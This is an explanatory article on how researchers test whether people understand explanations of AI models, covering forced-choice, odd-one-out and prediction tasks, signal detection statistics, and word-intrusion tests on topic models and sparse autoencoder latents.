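# Human tests of whether AI explanations are understandable: forced choice, odd-one-out and prediction tasks

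## What is tested when people judge an explanation

Human tests of AI explanations are experiments that measure how well people understand an AI model after seeing an explanation of it. The models are mostly neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers. Nobody writes the rules a network follows, so even its makers, who can read every number in it, may not know why it labels one photograph "dog" and another "wolf". Researchers have devised many methods of explaining these models. The inventors of a method tend to find its results clear, and researchers use human tests to check whether other people do too. Participants, often paid volunteers recruited online, look at an explanation and then use it to do a task, such as spotting an item that does not belong or predicting what the model will do next.

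### What the explanation is about, and what it looks like

The smallest thing that researchers try to explain is a *unit*, which is a single neuron or channel of the network. A channel is a set of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in an image. For every input, the unit produces a number called its *activation*, which is high when the input contains the pattern, or *feature*, that the unit responds to. Units often respond to more than one feature. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah and colleagues, includes a unit that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies.

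Many researchers therefore work with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that splits the model's internal activity into many *latents*, only a few of which are active at once. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested SAEs in which at most 32 latents were active at once. Latents tend to be more specific than neurons, and so easier to explain.

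Other explanations concern the model's final output. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes local explanations, which give the reasons for one decision, such as why a bank's model rejected a particular loan, from global explanations, which give the patterns that hold for the model in general.

An explanation can take several forms. The simplest is a handful of *reference examples*, inputs that strongly activate the unit or latent. Another is a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of an image that matter most to the activation. A third is a synthetic image, which researchers make by starting from random noise and having a computer change the pixels step by step to maximise the activation. For language models, the usual explanation is a sentence that another language model writes after reading the reference examples.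 Researchers also combine forms. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) gave participants a synthetic image, nine photographs and nine heatmaps for each feature of six vision models.

An explanation can mislead people about what a unit responds to. One synthetic image in *Feature Visualization* looks like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. A more varied set of synthetic images suggested that the unit responds to fur instead, and the photographs that activated it included one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled a dog's coat. Another illustration, captioned "Animal faces—or snouts?", is also ambiguous.

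Suppose a latent in a vision model responds only to dog snouts. The photographs that activate it most are portraits of dogs, which all show a snout but also eyes, ears, fur and often a lawn. After studying them, one participant concludes that the latent responds to snouts, another to dogs, and a third to furry animals. Only the first is right, and how often the other two mistakes are detected depends on the test.

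### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". They sort methods for evaluating it by how close each comes to real use.

Doshi-Velez and Kim call the most demanding level of evaluation application-grounded. Experts do their real work using the explanation. For example, doctors diagnose patients, and the researcher checks whether they catch more errors. Human-grounded evaluation keeps human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it quickly and cheaply. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a stand-in, such as how few variables a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate where earlier human experiments have validated the stand-in.

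Nearly all the tests in this field sit at the middle level, for which Doshi-Velez and Kim give three example tasks:

- In *binary forced choice*, people see a pair of explanations and choose the one they find better.
- In *forward simulation*, people get an explanation and an input and must say what the model's output will be. Whether the model itself is right about the world does not matter.
- In *counterfactual simulation*, people get an explanation, an input and the model's output, and must say what would have to change in the input for the output to become a different, specified one. The term also covers the question turned round, where the researcher alters the input and the participant predicts how the output changes.

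Doshi-Velez and Kim also count the *odd-one-out test* as forward simulation. Their example comes from *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009), which studied topic models, programs that sort the vocabulary of a large document collection into themes. Chang and colleagues took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder, a word with low probability in that topic but high probability in another. They shuffled the six words and asked people which one did not belong. In the set dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow, most people pick apple. On Doshi-Velez and Kim's reading, the five original words are the model's true output and the intruder corrupts it, so anyone who finds the intruder must have understood the true output.

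That fits the scoring, since the model determines the right answer, but it fits what the participants were doing less well. Chang and colleagues gave them no separate explanation to apply to a new case, because the words on the screen were both the explanation and the question. The instructions also encouraged people to go by their own opinions, and when someone asked to see the "correct" answer, the researchers presented the model's choice as if another user had made it. The participants were looking for a group that made sense to them, not comparing it with a model as the researchers were.

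### Two meanings of "forced choice"

The term "binary forced choice" is more confusing, because in psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures perception, a two-alternative forced choice normally has a right answer. For example, a dim light appears in the top or bottom half of a display, and the observer has to say which. *Psychophysical Tasks and Methods*, a university handout by Loomis, explains that the experimenter scores whether this answer is correct, whereas "yes, I saw it" only reports the observer's inner state.

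Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon (2013), in *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods*, describe a colleague's rule of thumb, the "pigeon test", which a task passes if a pigeon could learn it from feedback alone. A pigeon could presumably learn to peck at whichever of two photographs contains a snout, but it could never learn to pick the better of two explanations, because there is no correct choice to reward. Morgan and colleagues add that forcing a choice does not in itself free a measurement from bias.

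Researchers who test explanations have used both kinds of task. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) takes its forced-choice format from psychophysics. Participants saw reference images for one channel of an image classifier, then had to click on which of two new photographs also activated the channel strongly. After each trial they learned whether they were right. The paper calls this both a two-alternative forced choice and a "forward simulation task". Both names are accurate, but the task is not what Doshi-Velez and Kim mean by binary forced choice.

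In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), some of the participants for each dataset compared five pairs of explanations. Both explanations in a pair were for the same prediction, and participants selected the one they understood better, a choice with no right or wrong answer.

It makes sense to give the two tasks different names. In a *two-choice test*, participants choose between two inputs, and the model determines which is right. In a *preference choice*, they choose between two explanations, and their judgement is the result. Ratings are closer to preference choices because they also record the participant's judgement. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) asked sixteen students to look at visualizations of SAE features and neurons and answer "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether each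 was interpretable. A participant who mistook the snout latent for a dog latent would still answer "Yes", so the rating wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### The snout latent in each test

In an odd-one-out test on a latent that responds to dog snouts, the participant sees several images that activate it and one that does not. Paulo and Belrose ran this kind of test on text, with four activating passages and one intruder drawn from passages that activate other latents. With pictures, an intruder chosen that way could be almost anything, such as a bus or a plate of noodles. A participant could then find it by thinking "dog" or "furry animal", or might notice only that the other pictures have grass in them. If the intruder is a dog asleep with its nose under its tail, the participant needs the more specific idea "snout" to find it.

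The two-choice test adds two *queries*, new inputs that the participant is asked about. In the full version of Borowski and colleagues' task, the screen shows images that activate the channel least on one side and images that activate it most on the other, with the two queries in between. The queries also come from these extremes, because the researchers wanted to measure the best performance people could reach. For the snout latent, the queries might be a dog's face and a field of maize, and a participant who thought the latent responded to dogs would again choose correctly.

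A participant can also succeed with no idea what the latent represents. If the weakly activating images include a lot of vegetables, the participant can rule out the maize and choose the remaining option. Colin and colleagues describe this as knowing what a feature is not ("not a corn detector"), and found that people scored above the 50% *chance level*, the score expected from blind guessing, even when the supposedly informative images gave almost no useful information.

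In forward simulation with a single query, the participant says whether, or how strongly, one image activates the latent, without another image to compare it with. The score therefore depends heavily on which images the researcher picks. Suppose a test has five dog portraits, which activate the latent, and five street scenes, which don't. A participant who believes the latent responds to dogs says yes to the portraits and no to the street scenes, and scores ten out of ten. If the researcher replaces the street scenes with five images of dogs seen from behind, which also don't activate the latent, the same participant says yes to all ten and scores five.

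Asking people for more detailed answers helps show when their explanation is too broad. In the user study of *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), people gave sixteen scores per image, each low, medium or high, for ten images, half of them strongly activating and half random. If a neuron responded to dogs but not to their tails, someone who thought it detected whole dogs would mark the tail too and lose points. Such detailed scoring is slow. The study covered only two SAE neurons, one for bare branches and one for bodies of water, and still took participants 25 minutes on average.

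A researcher might ask a counterfactual question about the snout latent, such as what change to this portrait would switch it off. "Take the dog out" is a correct answer, because removing the dog also removes the snout. The question distinguishes between the three participants only if it offers a choice such as covering the nose or covering the ears.

Colin and colleagues used two tasks meant to stop participants from finding the answer by elimination. In one, the participant clicks where the feature should appear in a new image, and the researchers compare the click with a heatmap of that image. This does prevent elimination, but a participant who thinks a snout feature represents the whole dog's face can still click in the right place, because the snout is in the middle of the face.

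The other task is *free description*, in which people write a few words saying what the feature represents. A human reader can tell "dog" from "snout" here, but Colin and colleagues had thousands of answers and scored them by computer. They measured how closely each description matched small crops from the nine photographs, taken where the heatmap peaked, and how similar different people's descriptions were to each other. If the feature represents a snout, "dog" would probably still match the crops quite well, because a snout is part of a dog, and the descriptions would agree perfectly if everybody wrote "dog".

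A test that asks people to describe a pattern in their own words can also fail someone who has understood it, because some patterns have no short name. Paulo and Belrose count a latent as interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell activating from non-activating examples, whether or not a short phrase describes it. By that standard, a participant who sorts every photograph correctly but describes the snout latent as "the front bit" has understood it.

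### Understandable, liked, faithful, useful

A good score might show that people understand an explanation, that they like it, that it is *faithful* (it accurately describes what the model does), or that it is useful for some purpose. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, Pinto and Paquette (2024) make similar distinctions and argue that an explanation must be both intelligible and faithful to be useful. Instead of liking, they use plausibility, which is how well an explanation fits human intuition. They say that preference choices only approximate plausibility and measure neither intelligibility nor faithfulness.

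Experiments show that people can prefer an explanation that doesn't improve their understanding. In the online study of *HiBRIDGE* (2026), participants watched clips of a robot interacting with a group, with explanations of its behaviour in either a hierarchical or a flat format. Shown the two side by side, they preferred the hierarchical explanations. But when they had to predict what the robot would do, they were about as accurate with either format as with no explanation. The pattern also appears outside robotics. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations improve people's own sense of understanding but have mixed effects on measured understanding, for instance in forward simulation.

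People can also like an explanation that they know is wrong. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) compared several types of explanation of what a software agent would do next. In interviews, some participants acknowledged that one type did not match the agent's strategy, but they still liked it at least as much as the alternative. They said it could have been true of an agent with a different strategy.

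Understanding and faithfulness are harder to separate, because the score on a test with a right answer depends on both. Pinto and Paquette regard forward simulation as a very direct measure of faithfulness because, they argue, nobody can predict a model accurately from a false account of it. This holds only if the false account and the true one give different predictions for some of the queries. For example, "this latent responds to dogs" is a false account of the snout latent, but it yields perfect predictions when the queries are portraits and street scenes.

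Low scores are also ambiguous. If people are given a false explanation, such as "this latent responds to cats' ears", they will understand it completely and do badly. They would also do badly with a true explanation that nobody could follow, and a researcher cannot distinguish the two cases from the score alone.

Pinto and Paquette raise a further doubt about what high scores show, and their own questionnaire illustrates it. Their model detects students who "game" a tutoring program, getting through it without learning. Participants see a student's actions as a grid of coloured cells, with rows labelled v01 to v24, and the model's patterns as smaller grids. They must say whether any pattern matches the student's grid. A careful person can do this without knowing what v07 stands for, or that the grid has anything to do with students. That person understands the explanation well enough to apply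 it, but a teacher would want to understand more.

How useful an explanation is depends on the task. Suppose an animal shelter counts its dogs with a camera, using a model that relies on a latent for snouts, and the count is too low every night. An engineer who has read that the latent responds to snouts will soon suspect that the model is missing dogs that sleep with their noses tucked in, but one who has read only that it responds to dogs has no reason to suspect the latent. The two-choice test might not reveal this difference, because both engineers could have scored full marks on it.

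## What a percentage of correct choices can show

Most tests with a right answer produce a percentage, and percentages from different tests are hard to compare. A score of 65% is better when each question has five options than when it has two. Psychologists, exam writers and food scientists, who have several ways to test whether tasters can tell two recipes apart, have long dealt with this problem. Researchers can apply their calculations to tests of explanations if they accept the assumptions behind them.

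### Correcting for blind guessing

The simplest correction assumes that a participant either knows the answer to a question or guesses blindly. Let k be the share of questions to which the participant knows the answer, and g the chance level. The participant gets all the known questions right and a share g of the others, so the score is p = k + g(1 − k). Solving for k gives

k = (p − g) / (1 − g)

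With five options, 65% correct becomes (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.56. With two options, 78% becomes (0.78 − 0.50) / 0.50, which is also 0.56. If the assumption holds, the two participants knew the same amount, and lucky guesses account for the entire 13-point gap.

Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, gives the same formula for a panel of tasters, some of whom always taste the difference while the rest always guess. Christensen adds that this split is almost always unreasonable to assume. It is no more reasonable for explanations, because someone who has studied the photographs for the snout latent may be sure about one query and have only a faint hunch about the next. The formula treats each hunch as either knowledge or a random guess.

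### Sensitivity

Signal detection theory, which engineers applied to radar during the Second World War, can account for hunches. It assumes that each option makes an impression on the participant, and that the strength of this impression varies at random. For the snout latent, the impression might be how snout-like a photograph seems. Photographs that activate the latent seem more snout-like on average, but a blurred one may seem less snout-like than a picture of a doorknob. *Sensitivity*, or d′ ("dee prime"), is the difference between the average impression from photographs that activate the latent and the average from those that don't, measured in standard deviations of the random variation. Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2010), in *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*, explain that food scientists adopted d′ because they needed a measure of difference that did not depend on which test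 they had used.

In a two-choice test, the participant picks the option that makes the stronger impression. The gap between the two impressions is d′ on average, and because both of them vary, its standard deviation is √2. The participant is right whenever the gap favours the correct option, which happens with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Turned round, this becomes

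d′ = √2 · z(p)

where z is the inverse of Φ. A score of 80% gives a d′ of about 1.19, and 83% gives about 1.35. To get a feel for the scale, Wichchukit and O'Mahony suggest remembering the two-choice scores that go with round values. A d′ of 1 corresponds to 76% correct, 1.5 to 86%, 2 to 92% and 3 to 98%. The same three percentage points therefore mean more near the top. Going from 80% to 83% adds 0.16 to d′, while going from 95% to 98% adds 0.58.

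With m options, as Smith (1982), in *Simple algorithms for M-alternative forced-choice calculations*, puts it, the right option has to beat the largest of the others. Suppose its impression has strength x. Each wrong option falls below x with probability Φ(x), so all of them do with probability Φ(x) to the power m − 1. Averaging over every value that x might take gives

p = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m − 1) dx

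where φ is the bell curve of the normal distribution and the integral runs over all x. This has no neat inverse, so researchers look d′ up in a table or approximate it. One of Smith's approximations needs only a calculator with a logarithm key.

Signal detection theory separates the two scores in the earlier example, which the guessing correction treats as nearly equal. A score of 65% with five options gives a d′ of about 1.49, while 78% with two options gives only 1.09. Someone with a d′ of 1.09 would score about 52% on the five-option test. The results differ because the two methods treat wrong options differently. The guessing model assumes that a person who knows the answer is unaffected by the number of wrong options. In signal detection theory, the person has only a hunch, and each added option makes a mistake more likely because it might look more snout-like than the right answer.

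### Why the odd one out is harder to find

Frijters (1980), in *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics*, tested signal detection theory on 18 employees of a poultry research institute. They smelled paper strips in sets of three, two with the same concentration of a scent and one with a different concentration. In separate parts of the experiment, they had to pick the odd strip, the strongest or the weakest. The chance level was 33% throughout. For the largest difference in concentration, two groups found the odd strip 54% and 57% of the time, but participants correctly picked the strongest 80% of the time and the weakest 91% of the time.

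The same participants did worse at finding the odd strip because nobody had told them what to look for. Suppose two people would both rate three photographs 2, 6 and 8 for how snout-like they look, and only the last photograph activates the latent. The person looking for snouts correctly picks the 8. The person looking for the odd one out wrongly picks the 2, because 6 and 8 are close together.

Christensen gives formulas for both kinds of task. The table shows what a person with a d′ of 1 would score on five tests, before and after correcting for guessing. In the fourth test, which food scientists call duo-trio, a taster tries a reference sample and says which of two others matches it.

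| Test | Chance level | Expected score at d′ = 1 | After the guessing correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-choice | 50% | 76% | 0.52 |
| Three-choice | 33% | 63% | 0.45 |
| Five-choice | 20% | 49% | 0.36 |
| Match to a reference, two options | 50% | 58% | 0.16 |
| Odd one out of three | 33% | 42% | 0.13 |

Going by the last column, this person would seem to know four times as much in the two-choice test as in the odd-one-out test. Frijters's published conversions agree with the table. They convert a three-choice score of 63.0% to a d′ of 0.99, and an odd-one-out score of 42.6% to a d′ of 1.05.

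Converting the smell scores to d′ also removed most of the difference between the tasks. Raw scores as much as 37 percentage points apart became similar values of d′. Frijters fitted a line relating d′ to the logarithm of the concentration. The average slope was 3.90 when people looked for the odd strip and 3.56 when they looked for the strongest or weakest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Each percentage was based on only 54 answers, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the tasks.

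The effect can mislead researchers who compare people's preferences with their performance. In an older experiment, people tasted two samples of distilled water and one of tap water, and they picked out the tap water more consistently when asked which they preferred than when asked which was odd. *Preference gives more consistent judgments than oddity* (Geelhoed, MacRae and Ennis, 1994) attributes this to the way people decide in each task, though some readers took it as a sign that preference was the more sensitive measure. Choosing a favourite, like choosing the strongest smell, means looking for one end of a scale. The same difference between tasks may be the only reason that participants consistently prefer one type of explanation but struggle to find intruders.

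It isn't obvious which row of the table applies to a two-choice test on a unit. *PsyPhy* (RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer, 2016) describes a common laboratory task in which an observer sees a sample and chooses which of two alternatives matches it. The experimenter may or may not say what counts as a match. A participant who has read "this latent responds to dog snouts" knows what to compare, so the two-choice formula fits. Borowski and colleagues' participants saw reference images instead, and had to work out what the images had in common. Anyone who failed could still choose the query that looked more similar overall, which is closer to the fourth row. A score of 76% gives a d′ of 1 by the two-choice formula but about 2.1 by the matching formula. The right d′ is probably somewhere in between, and may shift during the experiment as people learn from feedback.

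Odd-one-out tests with more than three items have the same complication. Craven (1992), in *A table of d′ for M-alternative odd-man-out forced-choice procedures*, used simulation to tabulate d′ for 3 to 32 items. Versfeld, Dai and Green (1996), in *The optimum decision rules for the oddity task*, showed that the best strategy depends on how strongly the participant's impressions of the items are correlated, and that the usual conversion holds only when the correlation is high. If the five options in the earlier example were passages of text with one intruder, the d′ of 1.49 would be too low, because that value applies only if the participant knew what to look for. How much too low depends on the participant's strategy, which cannot be inferred from the percentage.

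### How many answers are enough

Someone who guesses blindly on 20 two-choice trials will get 14 or more right almost 6% of the time and 15 or more about 2% of the time. A result usually counts as better than chance if guessing would produce it at most 5% of the time, so a participant needs 15 correct answers. With ten trials of five options each, the participant needs 5, which a guesser reaches about 3% of the time.

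Some people who guess will meet these thresholds, and some who understand will miss them. If a researcher tests 100 units on 20 trials each and everybody guesses, about two units will still appear to beat chance. Christensen calculates that a person whose true rate is 75% reaches 15 out of 20 only 62% of the time. Estimates of d′ are just as rough. In one of Christensen's examples, 10 right answers in 15 three-choice trials give a d′ of 1.12, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 2.00, a range that runs from barely noticing a difference to seeing it nearly every time.

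The number of trials needed depends heavily on the test format. Christensen calculates that a researcher needs 297 trials of the three-item odd-one-out test to have an 80% chance of detecting a d′ of 0.9. About two dozen forced-choice trials with three options would give the same chance.

Comparing two types of explanation takes even more data. If people choose correctly 83% of the time with one type and 80% with the other, the researcher needs roughly 1,300 answers for each type before the difference is statistically significant by the usual test. That figure assumes independent answers, but answers from the same person or about the same unit are not independent.

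Perfect scores cause a separate problem, because z(p) is infinite when p is 100%. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) used simulations to compare two common corrections. One subtracts 1/(2N) from a perfect score on N trials. Ten right out of ten then becomes 95% and a d′ of 2.33, while twenty out of twenty becomes 97.5% and a d′ of 2.77, so the estimate depends partly on the number of trials.

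Researchers also have to decide whether to calculate d′ for each person or for everybody together. *Visual discrimination of optical material properties* (2022) did both. It calculated d′ for each laboratory observer and averaged the results, but it pooled the online participants' answers first because each participant did each task only once. The two methods can give different results. If one participant scores 60% and another 98% on the same number of two-choice trials, their separate values of d′ average 1.63, while their pooled score of 79% gives 1.14.

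### Informed guessing

People who don't know the answer don't guess evenly among the options, as we have assumed so far. Frijters included some sets of three identical strips, where no answer could be right. Asked for the odd one, people chose the first strip 47 times, the middle one 26 times and the last one 35 times. Shuffling the positions solves this problem, because even a person who always chooses the first strip will then be right a third of the time. Shuffling does not help if people favour an option for its content, such as the brightest photograph, and the right answer tends to be bright.

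Exam writers call the use of such clues informed guessing. A student with partial knowledge crosses out the options that can't be right, or picks the one that looks different from the rest. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same weakness in multiple-choice questions written for language models, which can score above chance when given only the options. In one example the options include styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink. It might also work out that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question is about recycling and choose the can because it is recyclable. Balepur and colleagues worry much less about the second route than the first, since a model that reconstructs the question has more or less answered it. They therefore ask models to guess the missing question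 as well, and flag an item when the answer is right but the guessed question is wrong.

Ruling out options helps most when there are few of them. With five options, a participant who rules out two raises the chance of a lucky guess from 20% to 33%. With two options, ruling out one leaves the answer. Suppose a participant has no idea what the snout latent responds to, but on 60% of two-choice trials one query is something like a field of maize, which resembles the weakly activating images. The participant rules it out each time, guesses on the other 40% of trials and scores 80%. The guessing correction gives 0.60, the share of trials on which elimination worked, and the two-choice formula gives a d′ of 1.19. Both calculations are correct, but neither result measures whether the participant understood that the latent responds to snouts.

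A researcher can instead measure how people score without a useful explanation, as Colin and colleagues did, and use this uninformed baseline in place of g. If people reach 80% without the explanation and 90% with it, the formula gives (0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.50, so the explanation has removed half of the errors people made without it. This baseline is better than blind guessing, but the result doesn't show how people avoided those errors. The explanation might have taught them what a snout is, or only given them more things to rule out.

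### Letting people say they cannot tell

In a forced choice, participants must answer even when they have no idea, so the researcher can't distinguish a lucky guess from a confident choice. One remedy is to add the answer "cannot tell". Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, included this option in a protocol for testing whether people can still recognise heavily distorted images, and planned to report how often people chose it separately from their accuracy. In a test of explanations, a score of 75% might come from a latent that people half understand on every trial, or from one that is obvious on half the trials and baffling on the rest. "Cannot tell" answers would help distinguish these cases.

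Food scientists usually require tasters to choose an answer even if they are guessing. *A methodological review in sensory analyses of chicken meat* describes this rule for the triangle test, which is food scientists' name for the three-item odd-one-out test. The rule is needed because people differ in how large a difference must seem before they report it. A taster may perceive a difference and still answer "same" because it seemed too small to mention, which Wichchukit and O'Mahony call response bias. Forcing a choice largely avoids this problem.

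An extra answer also lowers the chance level. In the listening test of *Vocabulary Size Is a Key Factor in Predicting Second Language Lexical Encoding*, participants heard three made-up words, such as *lefo, lepo, lefo*, and said which was different or that all three were the same. With four possible answers, the chance level is 25% instead of 33%, assuming people guess evenly among the four. A cautious participant who answers "all the same" whenever in doubt will miss differences that they would sometimes have identified if forced to guess.

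Giving half a point for each "cannot tell" on two-choice trials can remove some of the unfairness to cautious people, because a guess also earns half a point on average. Suppose two participants each know the answer on 60% of trials. One guesses on the rest and scores 80% on average. The other says "cannot tell" on the rest and gets only 60% right, but the half points bring the score to 80%. A cautious person with real hunches would still score lower than by guessing, because those hunches would have been right more than half the time.

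Researchers can avoid the trade-off by forcing a choice and then asking how sure the participant is. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a model of choice between two options, confidence and understanding can rank tasks differently but agree when people are paid only for being correct. The proof assumes that people report their confidence truthfully. It also defines understanding as how well a person can expect to choose. Someone who confidently rules out the maize therefore understands the task perfectly in this sense, and would also have no reason to press "cannot tell".

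### When the options differ in more than one way

The formulas for d′ also assume that all the evidence lies on a single scale. Frijters lists as a condition of using them that the stimuli differ only in the strength of one attribute. Dilutions of a single scent come close to meeting this condition, but photographs don't. A dog portrait and a street scene differ in colour, setting, sharpness and much else, and a participant can use any of these differences. The review of chicken tasting similarly warns that if two samples in a triangle test differ in anything besides the change under study, the test cannot identify which difference the panel noticed.

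The assumption that people judge items on a single scale can fail even with simple material. *Some Memories are Odder than Others* reports memory experiments in which an unfamiliar item stood out more among familiar ones than a familiar item did among unfamiliar ones. Signal detection theory predicts the reverse if people use only a single scale of familiarity. They seem to have used a second kind of evidence too, and a d′ calculated from their answers would have combined the two.

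When the evidence a researcher cares about and the evidence a participant used lead to the same correct answers, no formula can separate them, so the researcher has to change the questions. RichardWebster and colleagues recommend replacing the single score with a curve. To compare image-recognition models, they made images harder in small steps, for example by blurring them, and plotted accuracy at each step to find where a model began to fail. A curve for the snout latent could start with a choice between a dog's face and a field of maize, go on to a dog's face and a cow's flank, and end with a dog's face and the same dog with its nose under its tail. Someone who thinks the latent responds to furry animals, or to dogs, would do well at the start and drop to about 50% at the end, while someone who understands that it responds to snouts would keep choosing correctly.

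## Odd-one-out tests on word lists, concepts and language-model features

The first odd-one-out tests of this kind used lists of words. Chang and colleagues used theirs, called *word intrusion*, to check whether topics mean something to a reader, as users of topic models tended to assume. Other researchers have since replaced the words with pieces of images, stretches of protein and passages that activate a latent. The instructions have barely changed, but researchers now choose intruders in many ways, and the scores depend heavily on that choice.

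### Word intrusion

A topic gives every word in the vocabulary a probability. The intruder had a low probability in the topic shown, so it was unlikely to fit the theme by accident, and a high probability in another topic, so people couldn't reject it just for being rare. The researchers removed proper nouns, which had required too much general knowledge in early trials, and told participants to go by meaning and ignore spelling and grammar.

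Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, answered each item. The score for a topic, called *model precision*, is the share of them who picked the planted intruder:

MP = (1/S) Σ 1(iₛ = ω)

Here S is the number of participants, iₛ is the word that participant s chose, ω is the intruder, and 1(iₛ = ω) equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. If six of the eight find the intruder, the precision is 0.75. Random guessing among six words gives 0.17 on average.

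Model precision measures people's agreement with the model, so it can be low even when they agree with one another. One topic from *New York Times* articles consisted of "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis", which the model had put in the topic, so at most one could have found the real intruder. The low score was fair because the model had grouped "taxis" with four words that readers thought were unrelated to it.

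Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model: latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), an older method called pLSI, and the correlated topic model (CTM), which allows for topics that tend to occur together. At the time, researchers usually judged such models by how well they predicted the words of documents they had not seen, and CTM generally did best. With 150 topics and a vocabulary of about 15,000 Wikipedia words, it ranked the words that occurred 852nd on average, while LDA ranked them 930th. But people had the most trouble finding intruders in CTM's topics. Across all the models, better prediction tended to go with lower precision.

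The test itself may explain part of this result. Chang and colleagues suggest that, because CTM finds correlated topics, the intruder for one topic may have come from a closely related one, which would have made CTM's items harder. But CTM also did worst on their second test, *topic intrusion*, in which people read the title and opening sentences of a document and saw four topics, three that the model had assigned to the document and one that it had given a low probability there. A low-probability topic should rarely be closely related to the other three, so hard intruders are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

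### Computed coherence and human scores

Human tests are slow and cost money, so developers looked for a score they could compute instead. The most popular, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), is high when a topic's main words appear near one another more often than their individual frequencies would predict. Researchers had found that NPMI correlated with human scores for older topic models. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) reviewed forty papers on newer models based on neural networks. All the papers claimed more coherent topics, but none had systematically tested the topics on people.

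Hoyle and colleagues then ran the tests themselves, with LDA and two neural models. D-VAE, one of the neural models, scored clearly highest on NPMI. People found the intruder roughly 70% to 80% of the time for all three models, slightly more often for D-VAE, but they rated LDA's topics highest. The researchers also simulated many comparisons between two models by drawing random sets of topics. Of the differences that were significant on the best computed measures, about 30% did not appear in people's intruder scores, and about 20% did not appear in their ratings.

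Unfamiliar words explain some of the mismatch. Participants knew most of the words over 90% of the time for LDA and the other neural model, but only 70% of the time for D-VAE, whose topics included one on the parts of a warship ("waterline", "conning", "turrets"). When Hoyle and colleagues left out answers from people who didn't know the words, D-VAE's intruder score rose.

A topic can also fail the test when everybody knows the words. One LDA topic included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "market" and "broker", which describe the property listings in the *New York Times*. Only 23% of participants found the intruder, not much better than the 17% expected from guessing. Someone sorting the newspaper's archive would probably find this topic useful, but people who saw only a few of its words had little chance of seeing what connected "taxes" with "bedroom".

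Hoyle and colleagues calculated that a researcher needs at least fifteen people per topic to have a 90% chance of detecting a real difference between models, so the eight that Chang and colleagues used were too few. With eight people, one changed answer moves a topic's precision by 12.5 percentage points.

*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) used even fewer people per item, but chose them for their knowledge. The documents were 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals. Ten philosophy undergraduates took part, and five of them did word intrusion. Each item had four topic words and an intruder of matching average frequency. Of six topic models, Top2Vec had the highest computed coherence and the lowest intruder score, 69%. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence and the highest intruder score, 90%. Computed coherence therefore ranked the best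 and worst models nearly in reverse, though the confidence intervals were too wide for the order of the models in between to mean much.

The other five students did a new task, *topic word mixing*, which tests whether people can tell a model's topics apart. Word intrusion might miss this problem in a model that produced ten coherent topics all about quantum mechanics. Participants saw eight words and said whether they came from one topic or two. For the two-topic items, Prouteau and colleagues paired each topic with its nearest neighbour and printed one topic's words in bold so that nobody had to sort the words first. Top2Vec came first on this task, after coming last on word intrusion. Agreement between students was much lower than on word intrusion, as expected when the two topics are neighbours.

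### Word vectors and images

Word intrusion soon spread beyond topic models. Language software often represents a word as a list of numbers, called a word embedding, and readers usually can't interpret a single position in that list. Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot (2024), in *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding*, describe several methods for making the positions readable, so that the words with high values at one position share a theme. One of these methods, SPINE, applied sparse autoencoders to word embeddings in 2018, and its inventors checked the results with word intrusion years before anyone used the test on the latents of large language models.

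In tests of image models, participants usually see fragments of photographs that the model represents in a similar way. In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023), participants saw four fragments from one concept and one from another, and identified the odd one out 88% of the time.

*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) added a naming task. Each of the 72 participants answered 18 questions, half about concepts from the researchers' new model and half about concepts from an older one. In some questions, they looked for the intruder among five images. In others, they saw a set of images and named what it showed in one or two words, or wrote "no pattern". With the new model's concepts, people found up to 25% more of the intruders and gave names that were more alike,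 as measured by a program that compares meanings.

### Paulo and Belrose's test on latents

Paulo and Belrose adapted word intrusion to SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters. They trained four SAEs on different layers of the model and tested 56 latents, about 14 from each. Each item contains four passages that activate the latent and one intruder, all 32 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Chang and colleagues had used single words, but Paulo and Belrose used passages because many latents respond to several tokens in a passage, often next to one another.

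In the four activating passages, the researchers highlighted the tokens that activate the latent. The intruder has no such tokens, so they highlighted a similar number of random ones.

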